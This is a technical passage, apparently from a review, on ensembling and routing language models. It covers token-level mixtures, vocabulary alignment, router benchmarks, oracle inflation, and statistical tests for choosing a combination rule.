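Users can also weight models from different developers by how well each one predicts the prompt. *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a method that measures each model's perplexity on the prompt, then searches greedily for the weights that minimise perplexity. This is stacking, because it chooses weights by the loss of the combined prediction, with the prompt as the held-out data.

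Weights that depend only on each model's own perplexity are closer to a posterior, but far less concentrated. If two models have perplexities of 8 and 10, weighting them in inverse proportion to perplexity gives 0.556 and 0.444, however long the prompt is. After 100 tokens, the exact posterior odds are about 5 billion to 1 in favor of the first model.

Comparing perplexities is also misleading when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total log loss of 200 nats on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although they predicted the passage equally well. Comparing total log losses on the same passage avoids this error.

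*PICE* (2025), which describes a system for sharing language-model work between data centres and local devices, reports a related problem. Llama3-8B had higher perplexity than Qwen2.5-7B on every query, regardless of response quality. The models split text into different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. But even a comparison that corrected for this would only show which model assigns a text a higher probability, and the FlexOlmo mathematics tests give reason for caution about treating that as a measure of ability.

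*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the weights on the direction in which an instruction would push the base model's parameters during training. The method groups instructions with similar directions and trains one adapter for each of about eight to ten groups, all on the same base model. For a new instruction, it computes the direction, compares it with each group's average and converts the similarities into weights with a softmax. It does this once per query and reuses the weights for every token, which amounts to redrawing the hidden model at each token with probabilities set by the query. The combination outperformed a single adapter trained on all the data, but its members share a base model, so they are less independent than models from different companies.

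### Drawing one model for each token

Averaging the models' predictions normally requires running every model at each token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, point out that running one model per token is enough if the user samples tokens at random. Before each token, their method draws one model with probability equal to its weight and samples the token from that model alone. The probability of producing token y is then the weighted average of the probabilities the models give to y, which is exactly the linear pool.

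A model that the method has not drawn for a while must first process the tokens added since it was last drawn. It can process them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating one token, because most of that time is spent loading the model's parameters from memory. Nearly every model therefore still processes nearly every token, and the method saves time by processing those tokens in batches.

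The table gives speeds in tokens per second on an Nvidia H100 processor. The parallel version runs each model on its own processor.

| Models | One model alone | All models in turn | All models in parallel | One model drawn per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, Qwen-Math-1.5B | 63.7 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 58.3 |
| Openchat, Nous-Hermes | 54.8 | 27.2 | 34.2 | 51.3 |
| Openchat, Nous-Hermes, OpenHermes | 54.7 | 17.4 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
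| Openchat, DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B | 54.4 | 17.2 | 31.6 | 46.2 |

Drawing one model at random was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running them all in turn. Its accuracy differed from that of explicit averaging by at most 1.4 percentage points in either direction, as expected, since both methods sample the same distribution. On school mathematics problems, the two Qwen models scored 82.97% with random draws and 83.14% with averaging, while the better model alone scored 79.77%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, random draws scored 65.61% and averaging 66.05%, both slightly below the better model's 66.75%.

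The gains over single models are less certain than the speeds. Fu and colleagues tried constant weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best setting, a choice that favours the ensemble. They also restricted sampling to each model's five or ten most probable tokens. Unless the single models had the same restriction, some of the gain in accuracy could come from removing unlikely tokens rather than from averaging.

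Chan and colleagues got much worse results from averaging at each token. When they gave equal weights to two models with very different accuracies, two established averaging methods mostly scored below the mean of the models' accuracies. The researchers attribute this to the limit on whole-text mixtures, but that limit does not apply to token-level averaging. A simpler explanation is that with equal weights the weaker model supplies half the tokens, and one bad token can spoil an answer. The weight search by Fu and colleagues could avoid this problem.

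Random draws do not work for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. As in the earlier example with three possible answers, the token with the highest average probability may not be the most probable token under either model. Finding it therefore requires every model's prediction.

A token-level router chooses a model based on the text so far instead of drawing one at random. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) mentions a router from 2024, a trained classifier that picks a model at each step. Fu and colleagues expect such routers to perform better than constant weights, but the routers must be trained.

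Sampling is even simpler with posterior weights. Every model reads the prompt once, the user draws one model according to the resulting weights, and that model writes the entire answer. By the proof above, the answer has the same distribution as one sampled from the pool with weights that change with each token. Under fixed share, the drawn model also keeps writing, but before each token there is a probability α of a new draw.

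### Multiplying whole-text probabilities

The log-linear pool has no equivalent shortcut. For whole texts, it is proportional to Πₖ fₖ(x₁…xₙ)^wₖ, and finding the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one requires summing over all possible texts. Pooling and rescaling at each token is easy but gives a different distribution, because each rescaling discards information about how much the models disagreed at that token.

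Chan and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare multiplying the probabilities of whole texts with multiplying probabilities at each token. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared both products with the probabilities GPT-2 gave after a prompt asking for someone who was both a favorite physicist and a favorite author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-text product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product.

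Sequential Monte Carlo can sample from the whole-text product. The algorithm keeps several partial texts, extends each by one symbol and gives it a weight that corrects for the difference between that product and the distribution the symbols are drawn from. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the others.

When the search kept ten partial texts at a time, multiplying the probabilities from two prompts or models usually beat the better of the two on tasks such as database queries and school mathematics, but not on multiple-choice questions. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities did slightly better overall than multiplying them. Both methods require the models to agree, so they can exceed the accuracy limit on whole-text averages. However, keeping ten texts takes much more computation than drawing one model at random.

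### Models with different vocabularies

Two models' next-token probabilities can be averaged directly only if the models use the same tokens. Suppose one model has a single token for "unhappy" and gives it a probability of 0.4, while another has only "un" and "happy" and gives "un" 0.4 as the start of the same word. Averaging token by token gives "unhappy" 0.2 and "un" 0.2, as though the models had made different predictions.

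One remedy is a union vocabulary, which contains every model's tokens. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which each model divides the text so far into its own tokens, predicts the next one and gives probability zero to any token it lacks. UniTE, which Fu and colleagues use, takes the union of only the models' most probable tokens, which takes less computation. Neither version solves the "unhappy" problem. Restricting the models to the tokens they share removes the mismatched labels, but simply deleting the other tokens also deletes the probability the models gave them.

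Other methods map tokens from one model's vocabulary to another's. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes matching tokens by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. It also covers EVA, which aligns the vocabularies first and then, at each step, leaves out any model whose most probable token is not among the top-ranked tokens of any other model. This guards against poor mappings, but it also excludes a specialist model that is right when the others are wrong.

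Another option is to combine predictions less often. Some methods combine the models only after a complete word or longer span, which loses the probabilities within the span. *When to Ensemble* (2025) instead combines them only at token positions where the vocabularies do not conflict.

The most exact approach works with bytes, the units in which computers store text. Chan and colleagues convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. Both models in the example then agree that the next letter is "u". The full sum has too many terms to compute, so they keep only the most probable sequences. Predicting a word byte by byte also takes several steps instead of one or two.

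Posterior weights computed on whole texts largely avoid the problem of mismatched vocabularies. Each model can score the prompt in its own tokens, and the total log probabilities are comparable because they refer to the same text, although each total omits the usually small probability of splitting that text into tokens in other ways. If one model, drawn according to these weights, then writes the entire answer, the vocabularies never need to match.

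## Choosing one language model per query or pooling several

Pooling language models usually requires running all of them. A router, or hard gate, instead sends each query to one model and returns that model's answer unchanged.

### How to build a router

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models*, set out the usual recipe:

1. Run every candidate on a set of training queries and score each response, for example by whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests.
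2. Convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained text network that places similar texts close together.
3. Estimate from the embedding how likely each candidate is to succeed.
4. Send each new query to the candidate with the highest estimate.

Step 1 needs only a score for each response, so a router works even with models that return no probabilities.

Routers differ mainly in step 3. A k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) router finds the training queries closest to the new one and averages each model's scores on them. A cluster router sorts the training queries into groups beforehand and uses each model's average score in the group nearest the new query. A classifier router uses a network trained to output each model's probability of success.

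Suppose model 1 answered 14 of a query's 20 nearest neighbours correctly and model 2 answered 11. The router picks model 1, but if the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of that 15-point difference is also about 15 points. Using more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in queries that are less similar. If every training query counts as a neighbour, the router always picks the model with the highest overall accuracy.

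### When a pool beats a selector

If one model predicts a temperature one degree too high and another predicts it one degree too low, their average is right, while any selector, even an oracle, is off by one degree. Averaging works here because the truth lies between the two predictions. If the models are instead one and three degrees too high, the average is off by two degrees and the better model by only one.

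Pooling can also help when the answer is a choice from a list. Three yes/no classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority vote 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. The models disagree on 63% of questions, and the vote is right on 70% of those. Picking a model at random gives the right answer on only 57% of them, so a selector needs enough information about which model is right to exceed 70% and beat the vote. An oracle that always picks a correct model when there is one would be right on 97.3% of all questions. A vote can never beat the oracle, because at least one model must have given the winning answer, but pooling the models' full probabilities occasionally can.

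The gain disappears if the classifiers all make the same mistakes, because the vote is then right 70% of the time, the same as each classifier. Voting lowers accuracy when the models are usually wrong. If three independent classifiers are each 40% accurate, their majority vote is 35.2% accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting among repeated answers from one small language model similarly lowered accuracy on most hard science problems. Specialised models may also share biases outside their own domains and confidently agree on the same wrong label, as *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026) warns about image classifiers.

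Equal votes can also make a group less accurate than its strongest model. If a classifier that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. The two weaker classifiers would each need an accuracy of 75% for the vote to match the strong classifier alone. Weighting the votes solves this. For independent yes/no classifiers, the best weight is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the classifier's accuracy. The strong classifier then has a weight of 2.20 against a combined 1.69 for the other two, so its vote always decides the result.

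Dilution can be severe. Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, fine-tuned five types of small language model with many training settings. On one topic-classification dataset, with a tenth of the training data, the best single model had an error rate of 0.85%, while an equal average of five models chosen at random had an error rate of 31.6%. Greedy selection, which builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model helps most on validation data, reduced the error rate to 0.76%. It also had the lowest log loss in all 12 tests. Greedy selection fits constant weights, and the researchers tested neither a gate nor posterior weights.

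### LLMRouterBench

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets in two tests. One used 20 small models of about seven billion parameters each on 15 datasets, ranging from mathematics and programming to recognising emotions in dialogue. The other used 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table gives average accuracy on held-out queries.

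| Method | 20 small models (%) | 13 flagship models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

In both tests, the best router beat the best single model but did worse than a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. That rule ignores differences between queries within a dataset, but it has the advantage of choosing each model from the test results themselves. With the small models, the best routers gained 3.9 of the 5.1 points available from choosing by dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is how to distinguish broad domains such as mathematics and code.

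More elaborate routers did no better than Avengers, which sorts queries into 64 clusters and trains no network. With the small models, Avengers scored 71.94%, while MODEL-SAT, which trains about 14 billion parameters, scored 71.88%. RouterDC, which trains about seven billion, scored 61.3%, well below the best single model. Replacing Avengers' seven-billion-parameter embedding network with one of 23 million parameters lowered its score by only 0.9 points.

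The routers were least accurate when few models could answer correctly. On the 12% of test queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, Avengers was right 24.6% of the time, while choosing a model at random would be right at most 15% of the time.

In the flagship test, the best router was Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that can also take cost into account. The commercial router OpenRouter averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets where it had a score, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6% on them. OpenRouter chose from its own larger pool, which also included GPT-5.

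The router GraphRouter's score on ArenaHard in the flagship test looks doubtful. Its cheapest setting had almost the same scores and costs as the model Qwen3-235B on most datasets, so it probably sent nearly every query to that model. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests graded by another language model, the cost was again the same, but GraphRouter scored 85.1% and Qwen3-235B 74.2%. A difference in grading may explain this gap, and could account for about one point of GraphRouter's ten-dataset average, more than half of its best setting's lead over GPT-5. Avengers-Pro shows no such jump on ArenaHard.

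### Why routers level off

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best router on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The top five routers differed by an average of 0.22 points, and kNN was never more than 0.35 points behind the best.

Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are good overall but not which model will succeed on a particular query. They classed a query as hard if at most about 30% of the candidate models answered it correctly, or at most three in the smaller pools. Hard queries made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Routers kept sending these queries to the models that were strongest overall, even though the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool.

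Routers with similar accuracy can choose different models for the same query. Some pairs of leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of queries. Each router was right on some queries where the other was wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out, so the median difference in accuracy between leading routers was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

To see whether more training would help, Lu and colleagues increased the labelled queries from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger embedding network, and trained that network together with the router. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. A kNN router with the same extra data and larger network, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.4%.

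They suggest giving routers more information than the query, such as the beginning of each model's answer. Huang and colleagues use less compute by training a router, Lookahead, to predict features of each model's response from the query, so it can choose a model without generating any responses. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, Lookahead averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks, and the best earlier router averaged 37.9. Predicting responses thus improved the training, but the router's only input was still the query.

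### Equal pooling against learned routers

LLMRouterBench doesn't test pooling, so it cannot show whether combining answers would have beaten choosing one model. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same models in *RE-PRESENT*. They used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, four of them wholly or partly medical, with 1,000 test questions each and another 1,000 for training the routers. They tested one set of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and another set with 14 to 32 billion.

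Their pool is log-linear with equal weights, so it picks the option with the largest product of the five models' probabilities. It has no prior, likelihood or query-dependent weights, so it is neither BMA nor a gate.

| Method | 7–9B models (%) | 14–32B models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models | 72.8 | 81.1 |
| Best single model for each dataset | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| GraphRouter | 72.4 | 85.0 |
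| AgentRouter | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| LLM-Blender | 72.6 | 81.7 |
| Majority vote | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Equal log-linear pool | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 92.9 | 95.4 |

The pool had the highest average among the methods that query each model only once. AgentRouter, which learns a distribution over the models and so resembles a soft gate, was 1.3 points behind with the smaller models and 0.7 points behind with the larger ones. With the smaller models, GraphRouter did no better than the average single model. LLM-Blender ranks the models' responses instead of routing the query.

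These results show that better task recognition alone would not bring routing up to the accuracy of the pool or the majority vote. A router that identified every dataset perfectly, but could not distinguish between questions within a dataset, would only match the best single model for each one. It would score 77.7% with the smaller models and 85.3% with the larger ones.

The comparison suited pooling because the models were fairly close in ability. In the smaller set, the average member was 4.9 points behind the best model for each dataset. In the LLMRouterBench test of small models, this gap was more than 24 points, so an equally weighted pool there would risk severe dilution. Xiong and colleagues' results show some dilution even with closely matched models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, the best of the larger models scored 81.6% and the pool scored 79.7%.

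The pool has constant weights and no gate, but a model's influence still varies from question to question with its confidence. A model that gives every option the same probability has no effect on the ranking, while a confident model can decide the result. Confidence alone is a poor guide, though. On disputed questions, where no more than three of the five models agreed, Xiong and colleagues found that always trusting the most confident model gave 48.5% accuracy with the smaller set and 48.2% with the larger, compared with 54.9% and 53.1% for the pool.

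They also trained a classifier to choose a model for each disputed question, using the models' confidence and agreement with one another. The classifier scored 54.7% and 52.6%, almost the same as the pool.

Gathering new evidence helped more than improving the selection rule. Xiong and colleagues asked each disputed question twice more, once with only the two leading options and once with the options in reverse order. With the smaller models, a confident answer that stayed the same both times was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 36.4% for one that changed at least once. Adding the new probabilities to the pool raised accuracy on disputed questions to 58.9% for the smaller models and 57.5% for the larger. A classifier that used the same evidence to pick one model scored 56.5% and 53.2%, respectively. Average accuracy over all questions rose to 81.5% and 87.5%, but the smaller models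 used 43% more tokens and the larger 28% more.

### How the oracle exaggerates the possible gain

According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers are typically a few points above the best single model, while the oracle is about twenty points above the best router. Part of that gap is luck, which no router can predict. If five models guess independently and at random among four options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The oracle therefore scores 76%, while every possible router scores 25%.

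Lucky guesses inflate the oracle score more in larger pools. With 20 independent guessers, the oracle score on four-option questions is 99.7%. In LLMRouterBench, the 20 small models had an oracle score of 97.0% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, while the best single model scored 59.3%. An oracle score that high is almost no evidence of how much the models' knowledge differs. But luck doesn't explain all of the oracle's advantage, because the gap between the best model and the oracle was still 12 to 20 points on the three programming datasets, where a guess would almost never pass the tests.

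The disputed questions in the RE-PRESENT experiments show the same inflation. When five models disagree, their answers often cover most of the options. If every question had four options and the correct one were independent of the models' answers, the oracle would still score about 67% given how the votes were split. The actual oracle scores were 89.6% for the smaller models and 91.8% for the larger.

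Luck also enters when a model samples its answers at random, because the same model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two quantities that the usual oracle confuses. Let pₖ be the probability that model k answers a given query correctly. A router that commits to one model can succeed with probability at most maxₖ pₖ. If the models sample independently, at least one of them succeeds with probability

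1 − Πₖ (1 − pₖ)

If ten models each succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.1%. Gaining those 55 points over a single model requires running all ten and being able to recognise a correct answer.

Chen measured this difference using 30 responses per question from each of 11 open models. It was 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on the harder problems in MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. These figures are far below 55 because most models were reliably right or reliably wrong on most questions.

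*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) repeated the MATH-500 measurement with three newer models, two of them reasoning models that scored 96.1% each. Choosing a model for each problem with every model's success probability known would have raised accuracy to at most 97.4%, and running all three models would have added another 0.6 points. Sampling the smallest model three times gave about the same chance of at least one correct answer as running each of the three models once. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for any method to improve accuracy, so the result may not hold on harder tasks.

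An oracle calculated from one response per model is also noisy. For the same three models, it ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 responses Chen used.

Lu and colleagues checked whether sampling luck explained their plateau. They drew ten responses from each model and counted a model as right on a query only if most of its responses were correct. The oracle score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This check removes luck that varies between responses, but a model that always guesses "B" on a question it does not understand will still look like an expert whenever the answer is B.

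Using the same responses to choose an option and to score it further inflates an oracle's apparent gains. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* considers an oracle that picks, for each problem, how many of a model's answers to put to a vote. The oracle appeared to gain 14 points over a single answer for one model and 17 for the other, but after correction the gains were probably 10 to 12 and 11 to 14. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) finds that uncorrected oracles overestimated quality by much less, 1.2% on average, but overestimated cost savings by 37.5%.

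### Combining free-form answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to pool because every model assigns probabilities to the same options. Two models writing an essay or a program almost never produce the same text, so averaging the probabilities of whole responses doesn't identify a shared answer. The three common substitutes are voting, ranking and fusion.

Voting works if a program can extract a short final answer, such as a number. For longer answers, voting needs a rule for when two responses count as the same, and *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of majority voting. Some methods measure similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, and favour the response most similar to the others. But BLEU can rate contradictory responses as similar, because sentences such as "the drug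 is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" share nearly all their words. Other methods have the models debate and revise their answers before the vote.

Ranking generates one response per model and uses a separate model to choose the best. Huang and colleagues tested this with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. On their scale from random choice to the oracle, the reward model averaged 48.8 and their own router averaged 40.8. The reward model scored higher than the router on all five benchmarks of instruction-following and mathematics.

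The reward model did worse on the two programming benchmarks, scoring 50.0 and 28.6, while Lookahead scored 67.7 and 53.0. Lookahead's scores there exactly matched those of the one candidate specialised in code, so it probably sent that model every programming query. Access to the responses is an advantage only if the judge can identify the correct ones, and a reward model may not detect a bug that makes a program fail its tests.

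In fusion, a language model writes a new response based on several existing ones. LLM-Blender, for example, compares responses in pairs and then fuses the best. A fused answer can combine correct parts of different responses, so it can be right when every original response is wrong, but it can also introduce an error that none of them contained.

Both ranking and fusion require running several candidates as well as the model that judges or rewrites their responses. A router runs only one candidate but can't correct that candidate's mistakes.

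### The missing test of posterior weights

No published study appears to compare true posterior weights, computed from labelled answers, with a router or an equal pool on current language models. LLMRouterBench and *The Routing Plateau* test hard gates, and *RE-PRESENT* uses an equally weighted pool. The FlexOlmo experiments come closer, but their output averaging used tempered weights based on the probability of the query text.

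Some related work applies posterior weights to statistical models that a language model helped write, not to language models themselves. *ANCHOR* does this, as do Bhide and colleagues, who weight programs. Their experiments build on *Large Language Bayes* (2025), which multiplies each program's marginal likelihood by the probability that the language model writes that program.

The LLMRouterBench scores allow a rough prediction of BMA's performance. The prediction assumes that each of the 20 small models has an unknown but constant chance of being right, as in the earlier method for models that return only text. Over the roughly 8,000 training queries, the best model, Qwen3-8B, would lead the next best by about 150 nats. BMA would therefore put essentially all its weight on Qwen3-8B and score 68.0%, 3.9 points below the best router.

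Separate posterior weights for each dataset would usually select the best model for that dataset, bringing the score close to 73.1%, slightly above the best router. The user would need to know what kind of task each query is. This prediction is also based only on counts of right and wrong answers. Weights based on the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers could favour a different model, particularly if the most accurate one is often confidently wrong.

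## Testing which rule is better for a given set of models

The best rule depends on the models and the queries, so users need to test the rules on their own models and queries. All the rules can use the same stored predictions, so each frozen candidate model has to run only once.

### Collecting and splitting the queries

The labelled queries should come from the intended use, in roughly the proportions expected there. A hospital should use recent X-rays from its own scanners, including the ambiguous ones.

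The next step is to check whether any candidate was trained on these queries. The user can search public training data for identical images or long shared word sequences, or use questions written after the models' training cut-offs if the data are private. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested 14 recent models on 294 questions. The coding questions predated most of the models' cut-offs, and Lee did not control for this. A model that had memorised the solutions would look like a coding specialist, and a gate would learn to give it more weight on coding questions.

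Scores can also be misleading. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that grading by a language model and grading by exact matching gave results 13 points apart on MMLU, and recommends reporting both. When Lee ran every question twice with the same settings and randomness set to zero, 5.37% of the scores changed.

The user then splits the queries into three parts, one to fit the weights, one to choose among the rules and one to report the result. With 4,000 queries, a reasonable split would be 1,000 for fitting, 1,000 for choosing and 2,000 for reporting. Related queries must stay in the same part.

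### Comparing the rules in order

The order below adds one assumption or one kind of flexibility at a time.

1. Best single model, chosen on the fitting part.
2. Equal weights, which need no fitting. If they do worse than the best single model, weak candidates are probably diluting the pool.
3. Posterior weights, computed from each model's total log probability on the fitting part.
4. Stacked constant weights. If they beat posterior weights, a fixed mixture predicts better than the model that BMA favours.
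5. A soft gate. Its gain over stacking is the benefit of letting the weights depend on the query.
6. A hard gate. Its loss relative to the soft gate is the price of using only one model per query.

Comparing only posterior weights with a gate would mix the gain from better constant weights with the gain from varying them.

Refitting the weights on different subsets also helps. *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial on stacking, refits them across five splits and finds that one model's weight stays between 0.694 and 0.819.

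The user picks a rule using the second part of the data, preferring the simpler one if two are nearly tied. The user then uses the third part once, to compare that rule with the best single model. If the rule is a gate and it performs better, the user should also compare it with a model trained directly on the same labels as the gate.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the query

Before training a gate, the user can check whether different models do better on different kinds of query:

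1. Divide the queries into regions using only their inputs. The regions could be languages, task types or clusters of embeddings.
2. Split the queries in half at random. On the first half, find the best model in each region and the best model overall.
3. On the second half, compare the loss from using each region's chosen model with the loss from using the overall choice everywhere.
4. Swap the halves, repeat and average the two gains.
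5. Shuffle the region labels and run the test again. The gain should fall to about zero or below.

In the two-model example, suppose 80% of the queries in one region are type A and 80% in the other are type B. Using the better model in each region gives a mean loss of 0.270 nats, against 0.399 for using model 1 everywhere. Choosing by region therefore achieves 0.129 of the 0.235 nats that a perfect gate would gain over model 1.

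Choosing the best model for each region and scoring it on the same queries can show a gain that isn't real. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time in every region, with independent errors, and there are eight regions with 25 queries each. Using the model with the highest measured accuracy in each region will then appear, by chance, about 7 points more accurate than using the model with the highest measured accuracy overall.

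The effect is also large in real data. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained one vision-language model five times with different random seeds. They drew 16 responses from each copy on 240 geometry problems and counted a problem as covered if the copy's success rate was at least 10%. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 points over the best single copy. Randomly reassigning the responses among the copies produced an average gain of 9.6 points. Choosing the best copy using half the responses and scoring it on the other half reduced the gain to 2.0 points.

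In *VidRouteBench*, Wang (2026) found more real variation among 16 settings of video generators. For each prompt, Wang chose the best of four settings using one random seed and scored the choice on another, and about 47% of the apparent gain remained. A router trained on the real scores gained 0.188 on the paper's quality scale, compared with 0.010 for one trained on shuffled scores.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, developed a version of the region test that compares separate stacked weights in each region with one set for all queries. This version therefore measures the gain over fitted constant weights, not over posterior weights. They used five frozen regression models, eight regions and 205 labelled queries, and always measured the gain on queries left out of the fitting.

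Across 12 combinations of dataset and changed conditions, the estimated gain had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain on separate test data. Estimating the gain on the same queries used to fit the weights reduced the correlation to 0.36. In simulations, regional weights began to help once there were between 128 and 256 labels.

The test can still miss a large loss. On a dataset of online news, the estimated gain was near zero, but the regional weights sometimes did much worse than constant ones. Zhou and Lin therefore add a second check on 92 further queries, and use a more flexible combination only if the lower confidence limit of its gain over stacking is above zero. In another 12 runs, this procedure never did worse than stacking. It twice selected query-dependent weights, which reduced the squared error by 11% and 16%, and it rejected a combination whose error was over 30 times that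 of stacking.

A negative result applies only to the regions tested, because another description of the queries might reveal differences that these regions hide.

### Certifying a gain after trying many routers

If someone tries many routers and reports the best, its lead may be partly luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, a paper from August 2026, gives confidence intervals that remain valid after such a search. It separates three quantities: the oracle's gain over the best single model, the largest gain possible from the information available before any model answers, and a trained router's gain on new queries. The second cannot exceed the first, and the third cannot exceed the second on average.

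The method computes exact binomial confidence intervals for the accuracy of the oracle, each single model and each policy tried. The intervals are wide enough that, with at least 95% probability, they all contain the true accuracies. To get a lower limit on the best policy's gain, the method subtracts the highest upper limit among the single models from the highest lower limit among the policies, and uses zero if the result is negative.

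The experiment used eight language models from six families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It tested 11 policies, which were the eight models used alone and three trained routers. It included 200 questions from GSM8K and 300 from each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Best single model (%) | Best router (%) | Oracle (%) | Interval for the best policy's gain (points) | Interval for the oracle's remaining lead (points) |
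|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 0 to 12.2 | 1.1 to 18.4 |
| HellaSwag | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 0 to 18.8 | 13.9 to 38.3 |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 0 to 20.9 | 3.2 to 36.3 |
| MMLU | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 0 to 17.5 | 17.5 to 43.1 |

The best router captured 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's advantage. The oracle's remaining lead was reliably above zero on all four datasets, but the best router's gain was not. The paper's conclusion that strong routers beat the best fixed model is premature, because the gains amount to three to eight extra correct answers per dataset.

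The zero lower limits are also only weak evidence against routing, because the method compares separate intervals and does not account for the router and the single model answering the same questions. On MMLU, a router would have needed a lead of more than 15 points to get a lower limit above zero. The method is useful for ruling out very large gains, but a paired comparison on fresh queries is much better at detecting small ones.

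### How many queries the comparison needs

A paired comparison uses the difference between two rules on each query. Let d be the share of queries on which exactly one rule is correct, and δ the difference in accuracy. The standard error for n independent queries is

√((d − δ²) / n)

If exactly one of the two rules is right on 20% of queries, and their accuracies differ by 2 points, the standard error of the measured gap at 1,000 queries is √(0.1996/1000), or 1.4 points. A 2-point gap equals two standard errors at about 2,000 queries, but by chance the measured gap would still fall below two standard errors about half the time.

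*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of queries needed to detect a real difference with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about 7.85 times the variance of the per-query difference, divided by the square of the gap. In this example, that is 7.85 × 0.1996 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 queries.

The same formula works for log loss. If the per-query difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, detecting a gap of 0.05 nats takes about 785 queries, and detecting a gap of 0.01 nats takes about 19,600.

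Related queries provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Reaching the same precision would take about nine times as many questions.

Testing several rules on the reporting data calls for a further correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every pair. Six rules make 15 pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and the threshold rises for each larger p-value. Choosing one rule on the second part of the data and testing only that rule on the third avoids this correction.

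### Comparing the rules at equal cost

Pooling five models takes five calls per query, while a hard gate takes one, plus the usually small amount of compute for processing the query in the gate. A soft gate also calls every model unless it drops those with small weights. Posterior weights often require little more compute than a single model, because the user can skip candidates whose weights are nearly zero.

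A fair comparison gives the alternatives the same budget. If the pool makes five calls, the best single model could answer five times, with a majority vote over its answers, or a more expensive model could answer once. In Wang's tests, drawing four videos from a small generator and keeping the one a scoring model rated highest cost $0.296 and gave higher average quality than one video from a much larger generator at $0.298.

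For a hard gate, the right baseline is often a random choice between two models. Suppose one model is 70% accurate at 1 cent per query and the other is 80% accurate at 5 cents. Sending half the queries to each at random gives 75% accuracy at an average of 3 cents. If a router is 76% accurate at the same average cost, choosing a model based on the query has added only one percentage point.

Many routers have a setting that balances accuracy against cost. The user should choose it using the second part of the data, because choosing it from the reported results would exaggerate the gain.

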